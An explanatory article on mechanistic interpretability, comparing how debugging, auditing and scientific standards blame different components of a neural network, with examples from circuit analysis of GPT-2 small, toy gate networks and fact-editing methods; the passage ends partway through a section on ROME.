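# When debugging, auditing and science blame different components of a neural network

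## What must be shown before a component is blamed for a failure?

A neural network's behaviour comes from its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts over many examples, and nobody writes out the steps it follows. When a network gives a wrong or harmful answer, an investigator therefore can't point to a faulty line of code, but can record every intermediate value and rerun the same case with any of them changed. The field of mechanistic interpretability uses this access to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts. People want to use it, among other things, to identify which parts are responsible for a particular failure.

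The evidence needed to blame a component for a failure depends on who is asking. A debugger wants a small set of parts that can be adjusted to stop the failure. An auditor wants assurance that nothing else in the network could produce it, and a scientist wants a mechanism that also holds in other cases. A set of parts can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. Defining the standards exactly requires terms for the parts of a network and for the experiments that researchers run on them.

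### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which receive text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers). In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe a residual stream, a vector for each token that the layers use as a shared communication channel. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. A final step converts the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token.

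Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, a set of simple units, or neurons, that works on each position separately. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and Elhage and colleagues show that their outputs add up. An investigator testing whether one head is to blame can therefore subtract its contribution without changing those of the other heads in its layer. Later layers, however, compute from the altered stream, so their contributions may change.

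Besides heads and neurons, a direction in the residual stream can be a candidate for blame. The stream has no privileged axes, since rotating it along with the weights that act on it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A meaningful quantity may therefore lie along a direction that mixes all the numbers in the stream. Researchers look for such directions with a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations (the values a network computes on a given input) in terms of many directions that are rarely active and often interpretable. Each unit of a sparse autoencoder is called a latent. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, caution that several different sparse decompositions can fit the same activations about equally well, so a latent with a readable label is only a candidate and may have no special role in the network's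 computation.

A component is any internal part of the network that an investigator can intervene on, such as an attention head, an MLP layer, a neuron, a connection between parts or a direction in the activations. A circuit is a subgraph of the network's components and connections that is said to carry out a task. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that researchers who present a circuit typically don't claim to have found the smallest one.

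### The indirect-object task

Several experiments in later sections use the same small task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* and traced how GPT-2 small performs it. GPT-2 small is an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, and it is heavily studied because it is tiny by present standards. They measured its performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Over 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

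First, some heads detect that a name, here John, has occurred twice. Next, the S-inhibition heads (S for subject) move that information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces attention to the repeated name. Finally, the name mover heads attend mostly to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Including supporting heads, the circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads.

GPT-2 small also sometimes fails at the task. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave it 300 such prompts with eight different objects changing hands, and it got 79.7% right. It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts where the object was "the keys", but on only 7.5% of prompts with the other seven objects. Wang and colleagues only compared two names, whereas this stricter scoring counts any first word other than the correct name as a failure, even if it begins a harmless continuation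 such as one starting with "the". Some of the 42 failures may therefore have nothing to do with confusing Mary and John. An investigator has to decide what counts as the failure before looking for its cause, because a different scoring rule could select different prompts and lead to different components.

### What each intervention can support

The obvious first step is to look for activity that accompanies the failure, but that activity may not be the cause. Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared 24,576 latents from one layer across failed and successful prompts. The latent that differed most, number 17,491, was active on 42 of the 61 failures and only 3 of the 239 successes, and its automatically generated label concerned cryptographic keys. This suggested that the word "keys" might trigger an irrelevant concept that disrupts the handling of names. However, when they deleted the latent's contribution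 at every token of the keys prompts, accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. When they regenerated the prompts with several random seeds, the model still failed on 75% to 93.3% of the keys prompts, but a different latent ranked first in four of the five runs.

Ablation means deleting a component's contribution or replacing it with a neutral value. If a behaviour disappears under ablation, it depended on the component, at least relative to the chosen replacement. Zero is the simplest replacement, but *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score other models' answers, comes with a warning that zeroing pushes activations outside the range the network normally produces. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, so they replaced each head's activation with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which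 removes the information about who is who and keeps the grammar. An ablation that changes little is harder to interpret. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads together, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated, though that number alone could easily have led a reader to conclude that the name movers did nothing.

Noising and denoising use two runs of the network in place of a neutral value. Let the behaviour be the answer "Mary", and let a second prompt have Mary hand John the drink, so that the right answer there is "John". Noising takes a component's activation from the second run and puts it into the first. If "Mary" loses its lead, the original activation was necessary to maintain the answer. Denoising copies in the opposite direction, and if "Mary" now wins on the second prompt, the inserted activation was sufficient to bring the answer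 about. Investigators often report denoising as a recovery score, which Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes as

recovery = (g_patched − g_without) / (g_with − g_without),

where g is a measure such as the logit difference, taken on the patched run, on the run without the behaviour and on the run with it. A score of 0 means that the patch restored nothing and 1 that it restored everything.

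Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. Noising a component changes nothing if another can take its place, and denoising it changes nothing if the network also needs another component that is still missing. They also point out that a late component receives the output of everything before it. Inserting its activation can therefore restore a behaviour even though earlier components did most of the computation, so components near the output easily pass a test of sufficiency. What the experiment can detect also depends on the choice of second prompt. If the two prompts differ only in which name plays which role, patching will miss components that respond in the same way to both.

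When we apply these definitions to failures, the behaviour in question is the failure itself. Noising then means putting an activation from a successful run into a failing one, which someone debugging the model would call a repair. Denoising means putting an activation from a failing run into a successful one to make it fail.

Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations as it runs, to push its behaviour one way. If adding more of the direction reliably produces more refusals, for example, the direction can be used to control refusal. Joshi and colleagues argue that this does not show that the model uses that direction when it refuses without steering. The added vector may mix several concepts, or may work through a shortcut that ordinary inputs never activate. Similarly, they argue that patching finds a way to control a behaviour but does not establish whether this is the mechanism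 that normally produces it.

They also hold that necessity on a particular input is a counterfactual claim, which requires a model of what stays fixed when the component changes. This requirement is easier to meet in a neural network than in medicine or economics. Asiaee notes that the result is deterministic once the input and the intervention are fixed, so the investigator can rerun the case. The investigator must still choose a replacement value, and a claim of necessity is incomplete if it doesn't state that choice. Overstatement of this sort seems to be common. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supported.

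### Testing a whole circuit

Interventions on single components suggest a circuit; a further test has to check it as a whole. The usual measure is faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when the rest of the network is neutralised. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

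Here m is a performance measure such as the logit difference, C the circuit, N the full network and ∅ the network with every component ablated. A circuit that recovers nothing scores 0 and one that matches the model scores 1. The 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues reaches 87% of GPT-2 small's performance by a simpler measure, the gap between circuit and model.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, reasonable-looking changes in how one ablates the rest of the network often shift the faithfulness score significantly. Mueller and colleagues add that people use "faithfulness" for two different aims, finding the components that help performance and finding every component that affects it in either direction. A network can contain components that work against the behaviour under study, and only the second aim includes them.

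Faithfulness also doesn't show whether the rest of the network can do the task without the circuit. If two parallel paths each suffice for a task, either path alone is faithful, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They therefore test completeness by removing the circuit from the model, and the circuit passes if the behaviour is lost. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) built a statistical test on the same idea in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They removed a circuit and tested whether the performance of what remained was still related to that of the intact model. For the indirect-object circuit it was, so information relevant to the task survived outside the circuit's 26 heads. The circuit also failed their strict tests of whether it was equivalent to the full model and whether it was free of redundant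 connections.

### The three standards as tests

Let S be the set of components that someone proposes to blame. Under the repair standard, S is implicated if it is small and some adjustment of it brings the failure rate on known failing inputs below a threshold ε, while the score on wanted behaviour falls by no more than an amount δ:

there is an adjustment a of S, with |S| ≤ k, such that failure rate(a) ≤ ε and loss of wanted behaviour(a) ≤ δ.

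The adjustment might be an ablation, a steering vector or an edit to the weights. The debugger chooses the limits k, ε and δ, as well as the list of failing inputs.

The audit standard concerns everything that is not in S:

for every input x in a stated class X, and every set T of components outside S, T cannot produce the failure on x.

The strength of this claim depends on the class X and the word "cannot". An auditor has to say whether X includes prompts written by an adversary, and whether "cannot" still holds after further training. There are also too many sets to test one by one. If S is the 26-head circuit, the other 118 heads of GPT-2 small form about 3 × 10³⁵ sets. A single test that leaves everything outside S running would cover them all if extra components could never suppress a failure. But Wang and colleagues found heads that lower the model's score for the answer that the rest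 of the circuit supports, so relying on that test is unsafe.

The scientific standard asks for a described mechanism M, an account of what S does and how, and checks its predictions:

averaged over new inputs x and interventions i, the gap between what M predicts and what the network does is at most η.

"New" inputs are those that were not used to find S. Asiaee argues that such a score is meaningful only relative to stated distributions of inputs and interventions. In one test he describes, the investigator randomly swaps internal variables between two runs. Swapping each variable with probability 0.5 tests a much harder claim than swapping each with probability 0.1.

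The account of the indirect-object circuit makes a prediction that can be tested. If the model finds the answer by setting aside the duplicated name, duplicating the other name too should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence instead repeated John, the name already duplicated, the rate was 0.4%. This is good evidence that the account is partly right but incomplete, since the right name still had the higher probability in about three cases out of four. Wang and colleagues also concede that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

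The three standards differ in logical form, and with it in what a single experiment can do for them.

| Standard | What it asserts | What establishes it | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Some adjustment of S works | One adjustment that meets the thresholds | Only a search through every permitted adjustment |
| Audit | Nothing outside S can produce the failure | A proof, or an exhaustive check of the stated class | One input on which other components produce it |
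| Science | The mechanism of S predicts new cases | Accurate predictions on a fresh sample, within a margin of error | Predictions that go wrong on such a sample |

Deleting latent 17,491 was a decisive test under the audit standard. The failure continued without the latent's contribution, so something else could produce it. The result counted for much less under the repair standard, because it ruled out only one adjustment at one layer. Moghadasi and Ghaderi leave open the possibility that several latents share the effect or that the right place to intervene is earlier in the network.

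The sample size needed also depends on the purpose. By a standard bound that Asiaee uses, 738 randomly drawn tests are enough to estimate an average score to within five percentage points at 95% confidence, which may satisfy a scientist. An auditor who sees no failures in 738 random inputs can conclude, at the same confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.4%. That still allows about 4,000 failures per million uses, and an adversary would not choose inputs at random.

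### Who asks, and what depends on the answer

The repair question usually comes from an engineer who has a list of bad outputs from a product in use. The engineer must decide whether to apply a patch, and can often reverse it if complaints continue. A component that reliably controls the model's behavior is good enough for this purpose, even if the failure began somewhere else.

Auditors, who may be a developer's safety staff, an outside evaluator or a regulator, must decide whether a model is safe to release or keep using. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) gives "a model will never lie" as an example of the kind of claim that safety requires. He notes that this is a claim about the worst case, while machine learning normally deals in averages over a distribution. He tentatively proposes listing all of a model's features (its meaningful internal directions) in order to reason about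 everything it might do. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions the view of networks behind this plan.

In practice, developers make weaker versions of the claim. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in its models, where misalignment means pursuing aims the developer did not intend. This does not name components, but it has the same form as the auditor's claim, with a probability in place of "never". Anthropic supports it with experience of earlier models, facts about training and an alignment assessment, and acknowledges that some forms of misalignment may be harder to find than it expects. Outside checks on such claims can be limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) for the evaluation organisation METR.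 They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight.

Researchers who ask the scientific question must decide where to spend further effort. Olah reasons that if the same features and circuits recur across networks, work on one model carries over to the next; otherwise, each important model needs its own study. Early evidence from the indirect-object task was mixed. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues again found a small number of heads acting directly on the output, but not all of them attended to the two names.

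## Why can the standards pick out different components of the same network?

The three standards would pick out different components even if an investigator knew everything about a network, because "the components responsible" can mean either a set that can produce the failure by itself or a set whose removal stops it, and these can be different sets. The distinction is easiest to see in a car crash that an investigator can replay at will.

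### Reproducing a crash and avoiding it

In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) studied simulated cars that a neural network steers along a track with numbered obstacles. They treated the network as a black box and asked which obstacles explain a given crash. They removed obstacles and reran the simulation from the same starting state, so any change in the outcome came from the removal.

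Someone who wants to reproduce the crash, perhaps to get more examples of a rare event, starts from an empty track and puts obstacles back. Yaacov and colleagues define a sufficient explanation as a minimal set of obstacles that causes the same crash when all the others are absent. Someone who wants to avoid the crash starts from the full track and removes obstacles. A necessary explanation is a minimal set whose removal changes the outcome. A set is minimal if no smaller part of it would be enough, so one scene can have several explanations of each kind, of different sizes.

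In one example, a car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, and so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. If only obstacle 3 is removed from the full scene, the car still crashes, because 1, 5 and 6 are still there. Removing both 1 and 3 prevents the crash, although a track with only those two obstacles does not produce it.

Removing obstacle 6, the one the car hits, also prevents that crash. Yaacov and colleagues set this fix aside as uninteresting, and in their performance tests they declared the struck obstacle immovable so that the search had to find others. Their definition also counts any change of outcome as success, including a crash into a different obstacle. A necessary explanation is therefore a candidate repair, and someone still has to check what the car does instead. The equivalent of obstacle 6 in a language model is the final step that produces the logits.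 Deleting it prevents all answers, right or wrong, and the repair standard rules it out by limiting the loss of wanted behaviour.

The same definitions work for networks if components take the place of obstacles. A route is a set of components that can produce the failure by itself. A reproduction set is a minimal route, and a removal set is a minimal set of components whose removal stops the failure. The comparison isn't perfect, because removing a component can change what later components do, while taking an obstacle off the track doesn't move the others.

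Yaacov and colleagues also tested whether necessary explanations help avoid crashes. They generated crash-free versions of failing scenes by moving only the obstacles in a necessary explanation, and compared these with scenes generated by random search and by DeCaF, an earlier method that learns from past passes and failures. On a short, narrow, winding track with 19 obstacles, their new scenes were an average distance of 0.42 from the original, against 0.67 for DeCaF and 1.03 for random search. The ranking was the same on most other tracks. The experiment supports using necessary explanations for repair, but they did not try moving the obstacles in a sufficient explanation, so it does not measure how much worse that would have done.

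### Why a removal set has to break every route

The failure can still happen if one route stays intact, so a removal set needs at least one component from every route that is active in the case at hand. Mathematicians call this a hitting set. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proves that the smallest set that blocks a behaviour is the smallest one that shares a component with every faithful circuit. It also proves that the smallest faithful circuit is the smallest set that shares a component with every blocking set. A complete list of the faithful circuits is therefore enough to work out the blocking sets, and vice versa, but the two lists still have different members.

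The proof assumes monotonicity, which means that adding components to a set that produces the behaviour never stops it. Real networks can break this assumption, and so can a toy example that Hadad and colleagues use for another purpose. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and six parts, which compute

x2, x1, x1, x1 ⊕ x2, x1 ⊕ x2 and 0.

The symbol ⊕ means exclusive or, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network combines all six parts with this operation. Everything except the first part cancels, so the output is x2. The first part alone is enough to produce this output. The second and fourth parts together are also enough, since x1 ⊕ (x1 ⊕ x2) = x2.

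Deleting the first part makes the output 0 on every input. The second and fourth parts are still present, but the third and fifth cancel them. Deleting the third and fifth as well brings x2 back. If x2 were the failure, a debugger would see that deleting the first part had worked. An auditor could still object that an intact route remains and that only two other parts are cancelling it.

The car is probably not monotone either, since adding an obstacle can make it avoid a crash. If it were monotone, and the two sufficient sets in the example were the only ones, removing obstacle 5 would also prevent the crash, because both sets contain it.

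Removal sets can also be used to score single elements. Yaacov and colleagues define an element's responsibility as 1 divided by the size of the smallest removal set that contains it, or 0 if no removal set contains it. Obstacles 1 and 3 each score 1/2. Exact scores quickly become impractical to compute as elements are added, so the researchers estimate the scores from random removals.

The idea goes back to *Responsibility and Blame*, where Chockler and Halpern count how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on a given element. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other votes must switch before any single vote matters, and each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each winning voter has a responsibility of 1. Chockler and Halpern assume that the investigator knows all the relevant facts and how the system works, so a score of 1/6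 does not reflect doubt about what happened. They measure blame separately, as the responsibility an agent should have expected given what the agent knew. In a firing squad of ten where nobody knows who has the only live round, the marksman with that round has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

### Three ways for components to combine

Whether reproduction and removal pick out the same components of a network depends on how the components combine. Chen and colleagues break circuits down into three kinds of gate, each with one or more sender components feeding a receiver. In an AND gate, the receiver responds only if all the senders are active. In an OR gate, one active sender is enough. In an ADDER gate, the receiver adds up the senders' separate contributions.

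An investigator might test a gate's two senders one at a time. Noising switches one sender off while the other stays active, which shuts down an AND gate but leaves an OR gate on, so neither sender of the OR gate appears to matter. Denoising switches one sender on while the other stays inactive, which is enough to activate an OR gate but not an AND gate. An ADDER gate responds to either test.

Chen and colleagues state this result as a corollary. In a second corollary, they work out the smallest sets that reproduce a circuit's full effect and the smallest sets whose removal abolishes it. The table below combines both results for tests of one sender at a time.

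| Gate | Noising detects | Denoising detects | Needed to reproduce the full effect | Needed to abolish it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Every sender | No sender | Every sender | Any one sender |
| OR | No sender | Every sender | Any one sender | Every sender |
| ADDER | Every sender | Every sender | Every sender | Every sender |

The problem with OR gates is an old one for theories that define a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that such theories miss causes whenever several are each sufficient on their own, and that interpretability research has the same problem because it borrowed its methods from these theories. Testing combinations of components would solve it in principle, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of components.

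Some search methods find part of an OR gate anyway. A greedy search goes through the components in order and drops any whose removal changes nothing. Once it has dropped one sender of an OR gate, the other becomes critical, so the search keeps it. The resulting circuit contains only one of the two senders, and which one depends on the order of the search.

### A network with four candidates

Chen and colleagues combine the gates in a small network that an investigator can understand completely:

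B1 = A1 AND A2

B2 = A3 OR A4

C = B1 + B2.

Only C is connected to the output. When the four A components are active, B1 and B2 are both 1 and C is 2. Suppose this output is the failure. Only the A components are candidates for blame, because removing C would be like removing obstacle 6.

To reproduce the full effect, we need both A1 and A2 to switch on B1, and either A3 or A4 to switch on B2. The reproduction sets are therefore {A1, A2, A3} and {A1, A2, A4}. To abolish the effect, we must remove either A1 or A2 to switch off B1, and both A3 and A4 to switch off B2. The removal sets are therefore {A1, A3, A4} and {A2, A3, A4}.

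A1 and A2 are in every reproduction set, and A3 and A4 are in every removal set. If one investigator reported the components necessary for producing the failure and another reported those necessary for removing it, both would be right, but their lists would have no component in common. They could also find these components by experiment, because noising one component at a time lowers C only for A1 and A2, and denoising one at a time raises C only for A3 and A4.

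An auditor has to list all four components, because each belongs to some route. Strictly, the set {A1, A3, A4} satisfies the audit standard for this network, because the only component outside it, A2, does nothing alone. But the auditor can't know this without tracing every route, including the one through A2. If another component later supplied what A1 supplies now, A2 would complete a route again.

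A scientist needs all four components and the gates, because they can't predict from the list of components alone that losing A3 leaves C at 2 while losing A1 cuts it to 1.

#### What counts as failure

The two sets of indispensable components do not overlap, partly because the example compares the full effect with no effect. An investigator usually has one threshold above which an output counts as a failure, and which components are indispensable depends on that threshold.

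| What counts as failure | Reproduction sets | Removal sets |
|---|---|---|
| C of 1 or more | {A1, A2}, {A3}, {A4} | {A1, A3, A4}, {A2, A3, A4} |
| Only C of 2 | {A1, A2, A3}, {A1, A2, A4} | {A1}, {A2}, {A3, A4} |

If C = 1 already counts as failure, A3 can produce the failure alone, and no component belongs to every reproduction set. The debugger still has to remove three components. If only C = 2 counts as failure, removing A1 repairs it completely, even though half the original effect remains.

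In a monotone network with a single threshold, the two groups of indispensable components must be identical if neither is empty. Removing a component that is in every reproduction set stops the failure, so that component forms a removal set by itself, and no other component can belong to every removal set. The standards can still conflict, though. At the lower threshold, A3 alone is enough to cause the failure, but removing it doesn't stop the failure. At the higher threshold, removing A1 is enough to stop the failure, but A1 alone doesn't cause it.

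Responsibility scores also depend on the threshold. If C = 1 counts as a failure, all four components score 1/3, although A3 can produce the failure on its own and A1 can't. If only C = 2 counts, A1 and A2 score 1, and A3 and A4 score 1/2. The score ranks components by how few must be removed together. This is useful to a debugger, but it doesn't show which components could bring the failure back.

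#### Which inputs the investigator has seen

So far all four components have been active at once. Suppose instead that every failing input in the debugger's list activates A1 and A2 but not A3 or A4. C is then 1, which we count as failure. Removing A1 brings C to 0 on every listed input. If the loss of wanted behaviour is small, A1 alone meets the repair standard, and the debugger has no evidence that another component is involved.

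The failure returns when an input activates A3. If the four components can switch on and off independently, 13 of their 16 possible patterns give a C of at least 1, and removing A1 stops the failure in only one of those 13. This may still be a sensible repair if users' inputs rarely produce the other 12, but the debugger can't tell from the list of failures how rare they are.

A scientist working from the same inputs might propose that the failure occurs when A1 and A2 are both active. This account predicts every listed case. On new inputs, it is wrong whenever A3 or A4 is active and A1 and A2 are not both active. If that happens on one input in a thousand, the average error is 0.001, which most scientists would accept. An auditor whose class of inputs includes even one such case would reject the claim that only A1 and A2 together can produce the failure.

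#### What removal means

Two investigators who use the same threshold and inputs can still find different removal sets if they remove components in different ways. For example, a network might fail when a sum is negative, where the sum is a fixed +0.5 plus the contributions of two components. On a failing run each component contributes −1, so the total is −1.5. On a successful run each contributes +2, so the total is 4.5.

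Deleting one component on the failing run leaves a total of −0.5, so the failure persists unless both are deleted. The only removal set under deletion therefore contains both components. Noising instead replaces a component's activation with the one from the successful run. Doing this to either component gives a total of +1.5 and stops the failure, so each component is a removal set by itself.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves that the standards can pick out different components in any model whose components simply add their contributions. Patching a component moves the output by the difference between its contributions in the two runs, whereas ablating it moves the output by the size of its contribution in the current run. Neither quantity limits how large the other can be. The resulting mismatch looks just like the effect of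 components compensating for one another, although components in an additive model don't do this. Trained networks are only partly additive. When Khemais compared 39 ablations in small transformers trained on a synthetic task, the additive model tended to predict their effects less well where the components interacted more (a rank correlation of −0.83).

#### Components that explain an intermediate step

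A scientist may also want components that a search targeting the model's output misses. For example, Pythia-70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists, so that "4" follows "1, 2, 3". An earlier search for the circuit behind this behavior had found a fourth-layer feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that fed into it. Mueller reran the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's answer, and found that features for particular numbers fed features for lists of numbers, which in turn fed features for increasing sequences.

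Mueller suggests that someone who only wants to edit or prune a model needs only the components that directly affect its output, but that someone who wants to know how the model will generalise needs at least some of the earlier ones. Including all the earlier components would make the explanation too large to read. A debugger and a scientist may therefore list different components even when the network produces a behaviour through only one pathway.

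### What "complete" can mean

Researchers often check for missing components by testing whether a circuit is complete. But "complete" has several meanings, and a circuit can be complete in one sense and not in another.

Wang and colleagues introduced the strictest of the common tests. They compare the circuit C with the whole model M while removing the same components from both:

for every set K of components in C, the gap |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small,

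where F is average performance on the task. They designed the criterion to catch a circuit that includes only one of two parallel paths: removing that path leaves C with nothing, while the model carries on with the other.

The 26-head indirect-object circuit seemed complete when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes such as the name movers. But 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all, so they also ran a greedy search for subsets whose removal would create a large gap between the circuit and the full model. They found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the intact model's logit difference. The worst subsets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not interpret most of them. Someone who tested only random sets and whole classes would have accepted a circuit that the greedy search showed to be badly incomplete.

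The removal test, which takes out the whole circuit at once, is weaker than Wang and colleagues' criterion. It covers only the case where K is the entire circuit, just as faithfulness covers only the case where K is empty. The tests give different results on the toy network when all four components are active.

| Candidate set | C from this set alone | C after removing this set | Largest gap under any K |
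|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A1, A3, A4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A1, A2, A3, A4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The first set is perfectly faithful but fails the removal test, and the second passes that test but is not faithful. On an input that activates all four components, only the full list passes all three tests. On the debugger's inputs, where A3 and A4 are inactive, {A1, A2} would pass all three.

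Agreement under every K does not always give the full list. Niels and Iván, two participants in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars research programme, constructed counterexamples. In one, a node A performs a task perfectly, and two other nodes always output −1 and +1, which cancel. Both the circuit {A} and the circuit containing all three nodes pass the test. But removing only the −1 node from the model ruins the model's output. The test misses this for the circuit {A} because it only removes components that are inside the circuit.

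In the same example, the circuit made up of A and the −1 node counts as incomplete because it performs badly, but removing the −1 node makes it complete. A failed completeness test would normally lead an investigator to look for missing components, but here the circuit has one too many. According to Niels and Iván, this happens because the completeness criterion includes faithfulness, so any circuit that performs differently from the model fails, whether it has too few components or too many.

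The auditor has a different requirement: a list of every component on any route to the failure, over a stated class of inputs. A careful removal test can come close to meeting it. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on four models that removed a circuit for animacy, the distinction between living and lifeless things, and then searched the remaining connections for a replacement. The search found almost nothing that could do the task, which is good evidence against a small backup circuit of the same type. The paper acknowledges that a search with a different objective or dataset might still find a backup, or that a backup might be spread over a much larger set of connections.

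Some researchers use the word "circuit" for something closer to the scientific standard. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tests, among other things, whether a set of attention heads still does its job on prompts that weren't used to choose it. The final circuit has 189 heads and, on its own, scores higher than the intact model. In two of its main groups, no single head is necessary in the intact network, so an investigator who removed those heads one at a time could have concluded that none of them mattered.

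### Redundancy and chance in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues tested how far their analysis of the toy example carries over to a real network, where gates are less tidy. They used GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, on completing a range of years with a later year, and on choosing a pronoun that agrees with its subject. They searched for circuits with three methods: one that is greedy, one that estimates the importance of each connection from gradients, and one that learns which connections to keep. They ran each method both with noising alone and with noising and denoising combined, looking for circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections.

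Removing the combined circuits damaged the model's performance noticeably more than removing noising-only circuits of the same size, as the analysis predicts if noising misses part of the OR gates. Faithfulness hardly changed for the greedy and learned searches, also as predicted, because one sender from each OR gate is enough to reproduce the gate's effect. An investigator looking only at faithfulness would have had no reason to prefer the more complete circuits. Chen and colleagues say that, for this reason, the value of their approach is so far mainly theoretical.

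They labelled connections AND if only noising found them, OR if only denoising found them, and ADDER if both did. They then removed one or two connections into the same receiver. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR connection did very little damage, and removing a second ADDER connection increased the damage. The labels depend on comparing circuits of equal size. If the sizes differed, some ADDER connections would be mislabelled.

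The OR gates mostly joined components that do the same job, such as several heads that detect the repeated name and feed the same S-inhibition head. Components joined by AND gates mostly had different jobs. One name mover head, for example, needed input from both an S-inhibition head and a head that detects the repetition. If failures have the same structure, a debugger who finds one component responsible for a failure should look for others that do the same job, because they are the most likely to keep the failure going.

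The gates also affect how much a repair harms wanted behaviours. Removing one sender of an OR gate should do little harm to a behaviour that uses the gate, whereas removing one sender of an AND gate would break the behaviour. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to pairs of tasks in the larger models Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. They write each task's circuit as a logical formula and count the requirements that can't all be met at once, because a simple count of shared components would exaggerate the conflict between the tasks.

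The components named can also depend on chance. Chen and colleagues generated 30 circuits with each method, changing only the random seed, and counted the connections on which pairs of circuits disagreed. For indirect-object circuits of 5,000 connections, including denoising in the search lowered the average count by about 510 with the learned search, 127 with the greedy search and 15 with the gradient method. The learned and greedy searches tend to keep one sender from each OR gate, and the starting values or the search order determine which one. Two debuggers could therefore run the same software on the same model and blame different components, even if both circuits are faithful.

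The gradient method's circuits varied much less between runs, but with noising only, the method misses all the senders of an OR gate every time, because it leaves every other connection active while it scores each one. It also showed the largest gap on the removal test. Repeating a search and getting the same circuit is therefore weak evidence that nothing is missing.

Besides OR gates, the sample of prompts affects which circuit researchers find. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that importance scores in GPT-2 small differ from one input to the next, even when researchers compute them exactly. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) tested the effect of sampling by drawing four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000. A modified search method made the resulting circuits more alike at a similar level of faithfulness. The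 paper also found that different sentence templates for the same task activate distinct circuits, so a circuit found on a mixture of templates may not match the circuit that any one template activates.

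## Can a repair succeed at a place the failure does not come from?

When editing one layer of a network stops a failure, the failure did not necessarily come from that layer. Experiments on factual recall show that edits at many different layers can change the same answer. The choice of layer seems to matter more if the repair also has to work on rephrased questions or after further training.

### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

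A natural way to correct a false or outdated fact that a model has learned is to find where the model stores the fact and change the weights there. The editing methods ROME and MEMIT follow this plan, and both work well. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tests whether they work because they change the weights where the fact is stored.

They located facts by causal tracing, the method that ROME's developers had used. The investigator first runs the model normally on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". The investigator then adds random numbers to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that they no longer identify the subject, and runs the prompt again. In this example, scrambling the subject cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Finally, the investigator repeats the scrambled run but copies in the outputs that a few neighbouring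 MLP layers produced at one token of the normal run. This is a form of denoising, and its recovery score, called the tracing effect, is here the share of the lost probability that comes back. A large effect means that the outputs of those layers carry information about the fact.

ROME changes one weight matrix in one MLP layer so that the subject leads to a new answer. It can, for example, make a model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. Hase and colleagues scored each edit by

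rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the new answer. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, completed correctly, and tried edits at nine different layers.

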